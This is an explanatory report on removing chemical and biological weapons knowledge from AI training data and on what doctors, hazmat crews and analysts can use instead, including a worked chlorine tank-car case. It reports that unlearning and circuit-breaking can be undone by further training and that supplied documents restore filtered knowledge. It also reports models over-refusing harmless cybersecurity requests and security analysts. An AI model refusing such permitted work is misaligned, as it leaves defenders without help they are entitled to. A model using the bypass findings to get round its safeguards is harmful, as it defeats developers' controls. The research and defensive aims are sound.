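# What defenders can use instead when general AI models lack hazard knowledge

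## What hazard filtering removes, and how to judge a substitute

Hazard filtering means removing text about dangerous subjects from a general AI model's training data so that the model never learns it. The subjects are usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and sometimes offensive hacking. Developers filter, or consider it, to keep malicious users from getting expert help. But people who protect others use much of the same knowledge. An emergency doctor has to recognise nerve agent poisoning, and a security analyst has to understand how an intruder got in. When the model lacks the knowledge, these defenders need a substitute, such as a handbook, a telephone line, a database or perhaps another model. The harm that filtering does to them depends on how good the substitute is and whether they can get to it.

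### Filtering, unlearning and refusal

A language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining. The developer gathers trillions of words of text, splits them into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Much of the text's content ends up spread across the parameters, so the model contains no separate copy of a toxicology handbook, for example, that someone could delete.

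Hazard filtering happens before training. A classifier, which is a program that sorts documents, scores each one for hazardous content. The developer removes the documents with high scores and trains the model on the rest.

Unlearning tries to reach the same result after training. Engineers either train the finished model to make the unwanted text less probable, or find and disrupt the parts of the network that carry the knowledge. Neither method works reliably. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that users can often still draw the knowledge out, or that other abilities suffer. A later Anthropic post, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes an experiment in which a little further training restored what an unlearning method had suppressed. A model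 trained without the text was much more resistant to the same further training.

Refusal leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests and adds classifiers that screen prompts and answers. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, of April 2026, shows how much of this knowledge a model can have. Meta tested Muse Spark, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the biology part of a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and all three scored between 88% and 90%. Meta could not score Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it refused too many of the questions.

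The difference between refusal and filtering matters in practice for defenders. Refusals vary by provider. On virology questions that biosecurity specialists had marked for refusal, Meta's assistant refused 86.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 47.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 2.2%. Someone refused by one model can try another, explain who they are, or apply for an exemption. The provider can also change what its model refuses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company began with that model to let users at every access level search source code for vulnerabilities, which is mostly defensive work. Such a change doesn't help with a filtered model, because the model lacks the knowledge. The gap may also be harder to notice than a refusal, since a filtered model could well produce a fluent guess.

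Most of the evidence about models failing defenders concerns refusals. For example, hosted models refused requests from security analysts during the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meta also found that four leading models refused between 2.4% and 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity requests. These cases are relevant to filtering only by analogy, in that they show what happens to people when a model's help stops. No published study appears to have compared how defenders perform with filtered and unfiltered models.

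### Anthropic's experiment of 2025

The effect of filtering on the model itself is better documented. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on text from which a classifier had removed CBRN material. They topped up the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models were trained on the same number of examples.

To choose a classifier, the researchers tried having a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge each document against a written definition of CBRN harm. They also tried a much smaller model that they had trained on labelled examples, and several methods that needed less compute, including a plain count of dangerous names. The large model did best on a test set, with an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right; 1 is perfect). The small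 model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run over the whole collection, so they used that. When they added the large model as a second check on real data, the filtered model answered the hazardous questions slightly *better*. They suggest that the definition of harm has nuances that a prompt captures poorly.

That matters to defenders because protective documents sit close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. A hospital protocol for nerve agent casualties, for example, names the agent throughout. The test set contained no such documents by design. Its harmful documents were a model's answers to hazardous questions, and its harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The researchers also read samples of what the filter had flagged in real data and judged the flags correct, but they don't report how many of the removed documents contained antidote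 or decontamination guidance.

To measure the effect they used questions from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the same family of tests that Meta used. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) gives its make-up: 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, each with four options, so that blind guessing scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, counting from the level of chance:

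(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The figure is correct, but it doesn't show what a defender would lose if a developer filtered a model of today's strength. If we assume, crudely, that a model either can answer a question or guesses blindly, the unfiltered model could answer about 12 questions in a hundred without guessing, and the filtered one about 8. By the same arithmetic, the leading models in Meta's biology test can answer about 85. The experiment therefore compared a model that had very little knowledge of these hazards with one that had slightly less.

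Other work suggests that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports experiments that removed single tokens instead of whole documents, across models spanning two orders of magnitude in size. For the largest, learning the removed subject took 7,000 times as much compute. If that holds for frontier models, a well-made filter could leave a much larger gap in the knowledge available to both attackers and defenders than Anthropic's did.

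The Anthropic team found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold the team chose, it saw no significant drop in those subjects or in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. These results are reassuring for a student, but none of the tests involved recognising, treating or containing a hazard, which is where a defender would notice the loss.

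### Why Anthropic did not rely on it

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company had decided against filtering as its protection against chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged filtering's main attraction, which is that nobody can extract knowledge the model doesn't have, whether with a clever prompt or by stealing the parameters. But he wrote that removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do in these fields. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models learn to look things up for themselves. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen prompts and answers, which it can update when someone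 finds a way round them. Wei did not rule out filtering in areas with little legitimate use.

If Wei is right, a narrow filter does defenders little harm because it removes little that matters, while a filter broad enough to stop attackers also removes general toxicology and microbiology. His point about look-up also applies to defenders, since a model that can fetch the missing documents for an attacker can fetch them for a poison specialist.

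Kyle O'Brien, who helped write *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering in open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), still had doubts. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a page of informal posts, he had earlier welcomed the 2025 result as similar to his own. Now he wanted to know how much legitimate knowledge in neighbouring fields Anthropic's models had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability. He also asked whether the filter was a simple list of banned words or a pipeline with several stages, and whether the team had replaced what it removed with harmless biology or added safe material afterwards to repair the damage. He asked whether the team had tested the models with textbook questions or with realistic tasks written by experts, and whether it had run these experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones.

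These are fair questions, but Wei's account has no numbers to answer them. In O'Brien's own work with 7-billion-parameter models, a multi-stage filter brought the WMDP score close to chance without notably lowering the score on ordinary biology, and replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology prevented most of the damage. Those models could still use the removed knowledge when someone put it in the prompt. O'Brien conceded that multiple-choice tests have many limits.

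The two men were also partly talking about different products. Anthropic keeps its models on its own servers and can screen every exchange. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so leaving hazardous knowledge out of the model is one of the few protections that might still work. The case for filtering is therefore strongest for open-weight models, which are also where defenders are most likely to encounter it.

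### How far developers filter now

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for *gpt-oss*, its family of open-weight models from August 2025, to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the CBRN filters from its earlier GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how far an attacker could push gpt-oss, reports that the company also cut several biology datasets by about half. It is hard to tell what the models lost because OpenAI has not published a version trained on unfiltered data.

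The 2026 statements are vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a data pipeline and the reduction of personal information, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Neither document names a CBRN category in its account of the data. Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its methods for Claude Opus 5, and its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) mentions removing illegal content. "Safety" and "classification" could cover a hazard filter or much less. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic cites live classifiers, access controls and security against theft of the model.

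Not all open-weight developers take the same approach to filtering as gpt-oss. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves filtering for individual harms to future work. Beam relies on refusals instead, and it complies with 81.5% of the harmless requests in its developer's tests.

Outsiders have little to check this against. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who heads the non-profit research group EleutherAI, said of the large companies, "They are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything." The best guess from the WMDP scores is that the leading hosted models have most of this textbook knowledge but are trained to refuse requests for it. For now, deep filtering of a frontier model seems to be only a possibility.

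Anthropic is reluctant to use filtering, which it calls "a blunt instrument", because each filter yields one model with one fixed set of abilities. A second version for a vetted laboratory would need another very expensive training run. With the research company AE Studio, Anthropic has tested an alternative called GRAM, which steers what the model learns about a sensitive subject into a removable part of the network. With four such parts, one training run gives sixteen possible versions, and trusted defenders could get a version that keeps a part removed from the public one. Anthropic has tested GRAM only on models of up to 5 billion parameters, measured how well they predict text, not how well they perform real tasks, and has not used it in any Claude product. It also admits that some knowledge may be too entangled with the rest for any method to separate.

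### What a defender loses

The harm to a defender is the difference between two outcomes, and the importance of the missing knowledge is a poor guide to it. Counterfactual loss is the value of a task when the person does it with an unfiltered model, minus its value when they do it with the best substitute they can reach before the deadline:

loss = V(unfiltered model) − V(best substitute within reach in time)

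Value here means whatever the task is meant to achieve, such as keeping patients alive or shutting out an intruder. The loss from filtering depends on the defender and the deadline as well as the subject, so the same gap in a model's knowledge may make no difference to one defender and a great deal to another. The loss can be zero, or even negative if a substitute such as a handbook is more reliable than the unfiltered model would have been. It is also small when the unfiltered model would have refused the request anyway. The filtered model also counts as a substitute when given the right documents.

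Whether a substitute is within reach comes down to four tests:

1. Does the knowledge exist in usable form? Something that only a few specialists carry in their heads is of no use to a crew that cannot reach them.
2. Can this person find it in time? A search that takes an hour is fast for a laboratory and useless to someone whose patient has stopped breathing.
3. Can they apply it? Correct guidance may presuppose training, equipment or a diagnosis that the reader doesn't have.
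4. Are they allowed to have it? Some sources and models are open only to people with the right employer, licence or clearance.

A substitute has to pass all four tests, and different defenders face different obstacles. A toxicologist knows the literature and often has hours or days. A crew of hazardous materials (hazmat) firefighters has minutes beside a leaking tank and may not yet know what is in it. An emergency doctor sees symptoms without knowing the cause. A small town's health officer may see a dangerous disease only once in a career and has hardly any staff. A security analyst has the skill but needs to handle real attack code, which is hard for safeguards to distinguish from an attack. A rural clinician may have to treat a poisoned patient with few drugs, a weak telephone signal and no specialist within a day's travel.

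## A filtered model that is given the missing documents

A defender who has only a filtered model can put the missing text into the prompt, for example by pasting in a treatment protocol and asking about it. This needs no retraining or second model, but the filtered model must be able to interpret text on a subject left out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* provides the most direct evidence that it can. In that paper, O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested their filtered models with and without the missing documents.

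### What the filter removed

The team set out to remove "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning biology that is harmless in itself but close to what someone would need for a weapon. They started with 24,453 research papers labelled in WMDP as this kind of material. A language model, Llama 3.3, extracted technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text from most of the papers, then checked that each was relevant to biological risk. That left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The filter passes any training document containing two or more of them to a small classifier.

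The team's strong filter deleted every document with two listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million, and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage of training on higher-quality text. The weak filter used the same rule in pretraining, but in the final stage it kept documents that the classifier cleared, and so removed only 4.96%. The classifier was still strict, deleting a document if any part of it had more than about a 1% probability of being unwanted.

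The blocklist looks worrying for defenders. A random sample of 100 terms includes "virological surveillance", "inactivated vaccine", "subclinical case" and "coronaviruses", along with the names of cell lines and laboratory kits. Much of this is everyday public health vocabulary. If a health agency's page about coronaviruses mentioned an inactivated vaccine, it would contain two listed terms, and the strong filter would delete it. The team kept a term if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the flagged papers, so up to 60% could be in ordinary biology. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted.

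A third version, the extra-weak filter, deleted a document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to be unwanted, and it removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If the classifier's ratings are roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter deleted in pretraining did not contain the material the team wanted to remove. The team chose to err in that direction because it cared more about letting nothing through than about keeping harmless text.

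### What the models lost

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in the final stage. The models differed only in their training text, so differences in their scores should come from the filter.

The team found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and that three other models could all answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. It removed those 405, leaving 868 multiple-choice questions. A second version, with 1,076 questions, hides the options and separately measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. Guessing scores 25% on both versions. To test general knowledge, the team used MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 school, university and professional subjects.

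| Model | Pretraining documents removed | Final-stage documents removed | Hazard biology, options shown | Hazard biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Extra-weak filter | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

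When the answer options were hidden, the strong filter reduced the model's score to the level of guessing. The extra-weak filter produced more than half of that drop (7.0 of 11.9 points) while removing about a ninth as many pretraining documents. A developer who wanted to spare defenders' documents could therefore accept less protection and keep most of the text.

General knowledge hardly changed. The team's favourable result for ordinary biology comes from high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those questions overlap too much with the hazard test. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the result doesn't cover infectious disease, the part of biology that an emergency doctor or health officer would miss most. The overall MMLU score does include virology, but only as one of 57 subjects.

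A defender could try to teach the filtered model what it missed. The team tried something close to this when they tested how well the filter resists attackers. They trained the finished models further on the flagged papers, for 305 million tokens in all, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. Getting the text is a bigger obstacle than the hardware, since the WMDP questions and papers together cost more than $200,000 to produce. A hospital or fire service that wants the knowledge back would have the same difficulty retraining the model as an attacker, and would probably have much less text to use.

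### Reading the answer from the prompt

Supplying the text in the prompt worked much better. The team took 1,000 abstracts from the flagged papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each. They wanted questions that experts could answer unaided, that non-experts would find hard, and that anyone could answer with the abstract. They tested the models closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

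*Deep Ignorance* plots the scores without printing the numbers. In a blog post on the paper, the team describes the filtered model as nearly at chance closed-book, so not far above 25%. Open-book, it scored only slightly below the unfiltered model. The team suggests that the best performance may come from combining what a model reads with what it already knows, and the filtered model had less prior knowledge.

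This is the study's most encouraging result for defenders. The filter removed facts about a subject but left the model able to read about it, apparently because the general biology that remained was enough for it to follow a specialist abstract.

But answering from an abstract that contains the answer is much easier than answering a question from the field. Claude wrote each question from the abstract, so the two probably shared much of their vocabulary, whereas a doctor starts from symptoms and may not know the technical words. The model also had four options to choose from, and nothing in its prompt was irrelevant, out of date or contradictory. The team compares this set-up to a search system that never fails. Claude was instructed to ask about how biological threats are made and to leave out biodefence, so the test contained no protective questions. Protective guidance uses plainer language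 than research abstracts, so a filtered model may well handle it more easily, but nobody has tested this.

The models were also too limited for a more realistic test. According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model, none of them follow instructions and they often repeat themselves. They can pick an option, but they couldn't write a usable set of steps for a doctor. In training they saw at most 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, which is enough for an abstract but too little for most handbook chapters. Current commercial models process text far better, so a filtered model as capable as those would probably handle supplied text better than these did.

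### Circuit-breaking takes the ability away

The same study shows how a developer can destroy this substitute. Circuit-breaking is a safeguard that engineers add after training. It acts on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. The engineers attach small trainable components to some of the layers (six of 32 in this study) and train them on two collections, one hazardous and one harmless. If *h* stands for the original activations and *h′* for the new ones, the training has two aims:

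harmless text: *h′* ≈ *h*

hazardous text: cos(*h*, *h′*) ≈ 0

The first keeps the model's processing of ordinary text unchanged. The second turns the activations for hazardous text at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers can no longer use the information in them. The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* describes the method as scrambling activations when it detects representations of the target knowledge.

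Circuit-breaking applies whether the knowledge comes from the model's memory or from the prompt. After circuit-breaking was added, the filtered models stopped answering the open-book questions correctly, even though the prompt included the abstract. Combining the two safeguards therefore appeals to someone trying to prevent misuse, but it also means that pasting in the right document no longer helps a defender.

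It is hard to say how badly the scrambling would affect protective text, because that depends on which documents the engineers put in the hazardous collection and how widely the scrambling spreads beyond them. EleutherAI's published scores show some spread. Adding circuit-breaking to the strongly filtered model lowered its score on MMLU from 43.2% to 39.5% and on a test of everyday common sense from 55.9% to 48.0%. A variant that also trains the model against simulated attacks avoided most of this damage and blocked open-book answers too.

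Anyone with the model's weights can undo circuit-breaking fairly easily. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled it in unfiltered models, and no model in the study withstood further training combined with the open-book abstracts. A hospital that runs an open-weight model could therefore probably restore the model's ability to use supplied documents, perhaps by accident while adapting it to the hospital's records. Users of a hosted model depend on the provider to do this. A classifier that screens prompts could also block their requests if it misclassifies a treatment protocol full of toxin names as a request for help with a weapon.

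Two developers could remove the same documents from training, and defenders who supply those documents might still find one model much more useful than the other. Anyone who plans to rely on supplied documents should test the model with the protocols they would use, because they can't tell from a description of the training data alone whether the model can interpret them.

### How retrieval works, step by step

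Pasting text in by hand works if the defender already has the right document. Retrieval automates the search for it. Suppose a hospital builds a retrieval system around a filtered model, and an emergency doctor sees a married couple who both have drooping eyelids, double vision and slurred speech. They are fully alert and have no fever, and the weakness is spreading from their faces to their arms. These are typical signs of botulism, a paralysis caused by a bacterial toxin that is sometimes found in badly preserved food. Many doctors never see a case. The essential advice is short. The doctor should watch the patients' breathing and call the public health service about antitoxin at once, without waiting for a laboratory to confirm the diagnosis.

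*Choosing the sources.* Well before that night, someone has to decide what the system will search. For botulism, the collection might include national treatment guidance, the hospital's own protocols and the public health service's emergency numbers. This choice matters more with a filtered model because it lacks most of the training that might help an unfiltered model detect errors in a bad source.

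The system splits each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because search works better on short passages and the prompt has limited room. A careless split can change the meaning. If the warning about laboratory tests is in one passage and the instructions for antitoxin are in the next, the system may find the instructions without the warning. Good systems overlap the passages and include the document's title and section heading in each one.

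*Indexing.* Next, the system makes the passages searchable. A keyword index records which words occur where and gives more weight to rare ones. Most systems also use an embedding model, a separate and usually smaller model that turns each passage into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system compares a question *q* with a passage *p* by the angle between their vectors:

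similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) ÷ (|*q*| |*p*|)

A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The embedding model doesn't have to come from the company that filtered the main model, so a hospital can choose one that has learned medical language. This makes up for some of the main model's missing knowledge at this stage.

The doctor types "two patients, droopy eyes, slurred speech, getting weaker". The system turns this query into a vector, finds the closest passages and adds the best few, such as the top five, to the prompt. The search can miss the right passage because the guidance may use terms such as "ptosis" and "descending flaccid paralysis", and the closest matches to the doctor's plain words may be passages about stroke.

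An unfiltered model can often improve a poor search because it has learned that these symptoms in two people who fall ill together suggest botulism, and it can search for that word. A filtered model may never have learned the connection, and then it can't form the better query. But a passage on stroke or muscle disease may mention botulism as an alternative diagnosis, and the model can then search for botulism if the system allows another search. The hospital can also add to its collection a table that links symptoms to diseases, so that the model doesn't have to supply the connection.

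*Answering with citations.* The system instructs the model to answer only from the passages, cite the passage behind each statement and state when none of them answers the question. To answer the couple, the model has to combine at least two passages, one on treatment and one on whom to call, and possibly a third on what to do if a patient reacts badly to the antitoxin. A model that lacks the underlying concepts may fail to connect these passages. The open-book test didn't measure this ability, because each question came from a single abstract.

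The model's answer can also differ from the text it was given. A model might write that the doctor should confirm the diagnosis before requesting antitoxin, because that's the usual order for most diseases, and cite a passage that advises the opposite. The doctor can use the citation to catch the mistake, but has to open and read the passage, which takes time when the patient may soon stop breathing. For instructions like this, it is probably safer for the system to use the model only to find the original passage and then display it in full.

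The documents have to be kept up to date, because guidance, telephone numbers and stocks of antitoxin change. Someone has to add and index the new passages and delete the ones they replace. If both editions remain in the collection, the search may return the older one because its wording is closer to the question. Dating every passage helps if the system shows the date. An outdated source is especially hard to notice because the search still finds a passage, the model reproduces it accurately, and the citation is correct.

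### What a missed search costs

Suppose the search finds the right passage in a share *r* of cases. A model's expected score is then:

score = *r* × (score with the passage) + (1 − *r*) × (score from memory)

The open-book test sets *r* to 1, and then the model's memory drops out of the sum. In practice it doesn't. Assume that an unfiltered and a filtered model both score 95% with the right passage and that the search finds it 80% of the time. Let the unfiltered model score 89% from memory, about what the leading models achieved in Meta's biology test, and let the filtered model guess among four options:

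unfiltered: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 89 = 93.8%

filtered: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 25 = 81.0%

Although the two models read equally well, the filtered one still ends up about 13 points behind. The 80% figure is an assumption, since no one appears to have measured how often a search fails when a filtered model has to answer questions from emergency or toxicology work. The calculation also treats a failed search as harmless, but the search may return misleading passages, which would hurt the filtered model more because it has less knowledge to check them against. Still, retrieval closes most of the gap when the search is good, and each improvement in the search helps a filtered model more than an unfiltered one.

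*Deep Ignorance* notes that a model with a search tool may add little for an attacker, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. The same applies to a defender. A doctor who already suspects botulism can look it up in a handbook, so the doctor loses almost nothing from filtering, whether or not the model has a retrieval system. A model would help most when the doctor knows the symptoms but not the disease, which is also when a filtered model is most likely to search for the wrong thing.

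### A database for trusted users

The team sees the open-book result as a weakness in open-weight models, where anyone can supply the missing documents. For hosted models, the team suggests that a provider could make use of this result by training one filtered model, keeping dual-use knowledge in a separate database, and letting the model search it only for trusted users. The provider would still need a way to establish who is trustworthy. The team makes this suggestion in a footnote in the paper and a paragraph in the blog post, and did not build or test such a system.

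Giving a filtered model the missing documents has practical advantages over training a second model. The provider can add or correct a document in an afternoon, and can withdraw a user's access just as quickly. It can also set access document by document, so that a poison specialist gets the toxicology and a virologist gets the virology. Anthropic's GRAM would also allow several versions of a model, but the training run fixes what each removable part contains. But knowledge in a database, unlike knowledge in the model's parameters, is subject to every retrieval failure described for the botulism case. The provider would also have to leave out circuit-breaking for trusted users, or the model couldn't use the documents.

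The gate protects only the database. If a document is also on the public web, an untrusted user can find it and paste it into the prompt, so the scheme adds protection only for material that is hard to get elsewhere. Most of what a frontline responder needs is easy to get. Guidance on recognising botulism, supporting the patient's breathing and reporting the case is already public, and a provider could attach it to the filtered model for everyone. This would help the doctor with the two patients, who has probably never applied for trusted access and can't wait for approval that night.

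## A chemical tank car: the reference tools hazmat crews carry

A fire crew at a leaking tank car can usually read a number on the car's side and look up the advice for it in a book in their engine's cab, whereas the doctor with the two botulism patients has to work out a name from symptoms. Suppose a freight train derails at the edge of a town on a dry afternoon with a light wind, and one car starts leaking chlorine, a toxic gas that railways carry as a liquid under pressure. The first engine to arrive comes from a small local department with no hazmat specialist. The timings below are rough estimates.

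### The first ten minutes

The crew stops upwind and uphill, well short of the car, and looks at it through binoculars. A diamond-shaped placard shows 1017, the international identification number for chlorine. One firefighter opens the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emergency Response Guidebook* (2024), a book of about 400 pages in coloured sections that the department produces with Canada and Mexico. The yellow pages list substances by number, and the entry for 1017 gives the name chlorine and refers to Guide 124. The entry is highlighted in green because chlorine is toxic to inhale, and the green pages give safety distances specific to it. Finding all this takes perhaps a minute.

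Guide 124 fills two facing pages, but the crew needs only a few lines at first. Chlorine can kill anyone who inhales it. The vapour is heavier than air and collects in low places such as basements and sewers. Anyone who goes near it needs breathing apparatus, and ordinary firefighting clothes give only limited protection. Water spray can reduce the vapour, but the crew must not aim water at the leak.

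As an immediate precaution, the guide has the crew keep people at least 330 feet away in all directions. The firefighter then turns to the green pages for distances specific to chlorine. NOAA's *UN/NA 1017*, an online data sheet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reproduces them:

| Chlorine release | Isolate in all directions | Protect people downwind, day | Protect people downwind, night |
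|---|---|---|---|
| Small spill | 200 ft | 0.2 miles | 0.9 miles |
| Rail tank car, wind under 6 mph | 3,000 ft | 6.0 miles | 7.0 miles or more |
| Rail tank car, wind 6–12 mph | 3,000 ft | 3.9 miles | 5.6 miles |
| Rail tank car, wind over 12 mph | 3,000 ft | 3.2 miles | 4.1 miles |

The crew can judge the wind without an instrument, since a light wind rustles leaves and a moderate one raises dust and loose paper. The zone to protect is a square whose sides equal the downwind distance, so its area changes greatly with the wind. By day, it covers 36 square miles (6.0 × 6.0) in a light wind and about 15 in a moderate one.

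Deciding whether the spill is small or large is harder. The dividing line is 55 US gallons, and a small leak from a large container normally counts as a small spill. A full rail tank car holds about 80 tonnes, and a crew with binoculars can hardly tell how much has already escaped. On this afternoon, treating the spill as large makes the isolation distance 15 times as long and the downwind distance 30 times as long. A cautious officer would start with the larger distances and reduce them once someone knows more.

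The printed distances are cautious estimates. *Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances*, the technical report behind them, defines the isolation zone as the area that only people directly involved in the response should enter. To set the downwind distances, modellers simulated thousands of releases of each chemical, using past accident data and weather records from 120 North American cities. They chose the distance that the dangerous cloud did not exceed in 90% of the simulations. If the car bursts and releases everything at once, the crew should double the distances, to 6,000 feet and 12 miles in this example.

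The guidebook gives less definite guidance on whether to evacuate the people in those 36 square miles or keep them indoors. The U.S. Department of Transportation recommends considering evacuation when a leak continues and the vapour hugs the ground, as chlorine does. It recommends considering shelter indoors when the vapour is toxic and people would probably breathe it on their way out. Both situations apply here, and a cloud drifting at 4 mph would reach houses a mile away in fifteen minutes. The officer has to choose, and will probably move some people nearby and have the rest close their windows and turn off the ventilation.

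### Telephone lines and databases

By the tenth minute the officer has reported to headquarters, which can alert the police and a regional hazmat team. The officer then calls the emergency number on the shipping paper, a document describing the cargo that a member of the train crew carries. If nobody can find the paper, the officer can call one of the 24-hour centres listed at the back of the guidebook, such as CHEMTREC in the United States. The centre gives immediate advice, contacts the shipper or manufacturer for details, and requests help at the scene if needed.

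CHEMTREC's *Emergency Response Guidebook* (2026), an article about the book of the same name, describes a centre with access to chemical professionals, toxicology and medical resources, and interpreters. The article gives no figure for how long callers wait. A call is slower than using the book's yellow pages, but the specialist can ask questions and give the advice about this particular leak that the officer needs to choose between evacuation and shelter.

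If a second engine brings a tablet, the crew can open NOAA's chlorine sheet in the CAMEO Chemicals database. The sheet has the guide number and the distances on one page, so the crew doesn't have to turn between three sections of the guidebook. It adds little else for the first decisions, because its figures come from the guidebook. CAMEO Chemicals is available as an app and as downloadable software, so a department can install it before an emergency.

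NOAA cautions that the guidebook's recommendations are for the first phase of transport incidents, not for spills at fixed sites. CHEMTREC says they may also help with early decisions at fixed sites, alongside training and the site's own procedures. If the same gas escaped at a waterworks, the crew would need the site's emergency plan as well as the guidebook.

The *NIOSH Pocket Guide to Chemical Hazards*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, is useful once the hazmat team arrives with instruments. It lists exposure limits and suitable respirators, so the team can tell what a meter reading means for someone working near the car. It doesn't help the first crew decide how many streets to evacuate.

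Ambulance crews and the local hospital can get medical advice from CHEMM (Chemical Hazards Emergency Medical Management), a US government website with a downloadable version, or by calling a poison centre, if their country has one. In the first minutes, before that advice arrives, crews can follow the guidebook's first-aid page. It advises rescuers to move casualties to fresh air if they can do so safely and to give oxygen to anyone who has difficulty breathing. It advises against mouth-to-mouth resuscitation, because the casualty may have inhaled the substance. It also tells rescuers to keep watching people who seem well, since the effects may appear later.

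After half an hour, the crew has the chemical's name, safety distances, basic treatment advice and a specialist on the phone. It could get all of this without a language model if someone has read the placard correctly.

### The same car without a number

If the placards showing the ID number are under the wreckage, the crew can't look up the substance in the yellow pages. The blue pages list substances by name, so they don't help unless the crew knows the name. The crew can instead look for a placard that shows only the hazard class, or compare the shape of the rail car with a chart in the guidebook. If neither works, it uses Guide 111, which covers mixed loads and unidentified cargo.

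Guide 111 has to cover substances that might explode, react with water, or cause poisoning or infection. It therefore gives general advice, with an isolation distance of 330 feet and no downwind distance for a spill. If the cargo is chlorine and the leak is large, the correct isolation distance is about nine times as long:

3,000 ÷ 330 ≈ 9.1

People several miles downwind would also need protection, but the officer would not learn this from Guide 111. Not knowing the chemical's name could therefore leave them unprotected.

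A placard that shows only the class can also lead to the wrong action. The placard for toxic gases directs crews to Guide 123, which allows dry chemical powder or carbon dioxide on a small fire. Guide 124, the correct one for chlorine, rules out both and allows only water. The U.S. Department of Transportation therefore instructs crews to switch to the specific guide as soon as they learn the chemical's name or number.

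The quickest remedy is often to find the cargo's name through the rail car's own number, which is separate from the cargo's number and which the crew may be able to read through binoculars. The guidebook lists the car number, the carrier and the shipper among the details to give an emergency centre. The centre or the railway can then trace what the car was carrying. A page near the front of the guidebook has blank spaces for local telephone numbers, including those of rail companies. A department that has filled them in may identify the cargo within minutes.

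If the paperwork doesn't identify the chemical, the crew can use symptoms. CHEMM has a tool that suggests what kind of chemical is involved from signs such as the size of a patient's pupils and the condition of the skin. Doctors use similar signs to recognise nerve-agent poisoning. But this method can't help until the substance has hurt someone.

A crew with the right detector may get an answer sooner. A common type of gas meter measures oxygen, flammable gas, carbon monoxide and hydrogen sulphide, but can miss a dangerous concentration of chlorine. Smell is unreliable too, since some toxic gases have no odour and others deaden the sense of smell.

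A specialist on the telephone can combine weak clues about a chemical, such as a greenish cloud that smells of bleach, coughing residents, and a pressurised car bound for a paper mill. A language model with good chemical knowledge might also help, because it could suggest candidates from a plain description. A filtered model might not link these clues to a chemical, just as it might not link drooping eyelids to botulism.

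Lookup by name also fails when several substances leak together, which can easily happen in a derailment. The crew may identify each one and still not know how the mixture will behave. Under the guidebook's instructions, crews should then stop using its flowchart and call an emergency centre at once.

### Keeping the tools up to date

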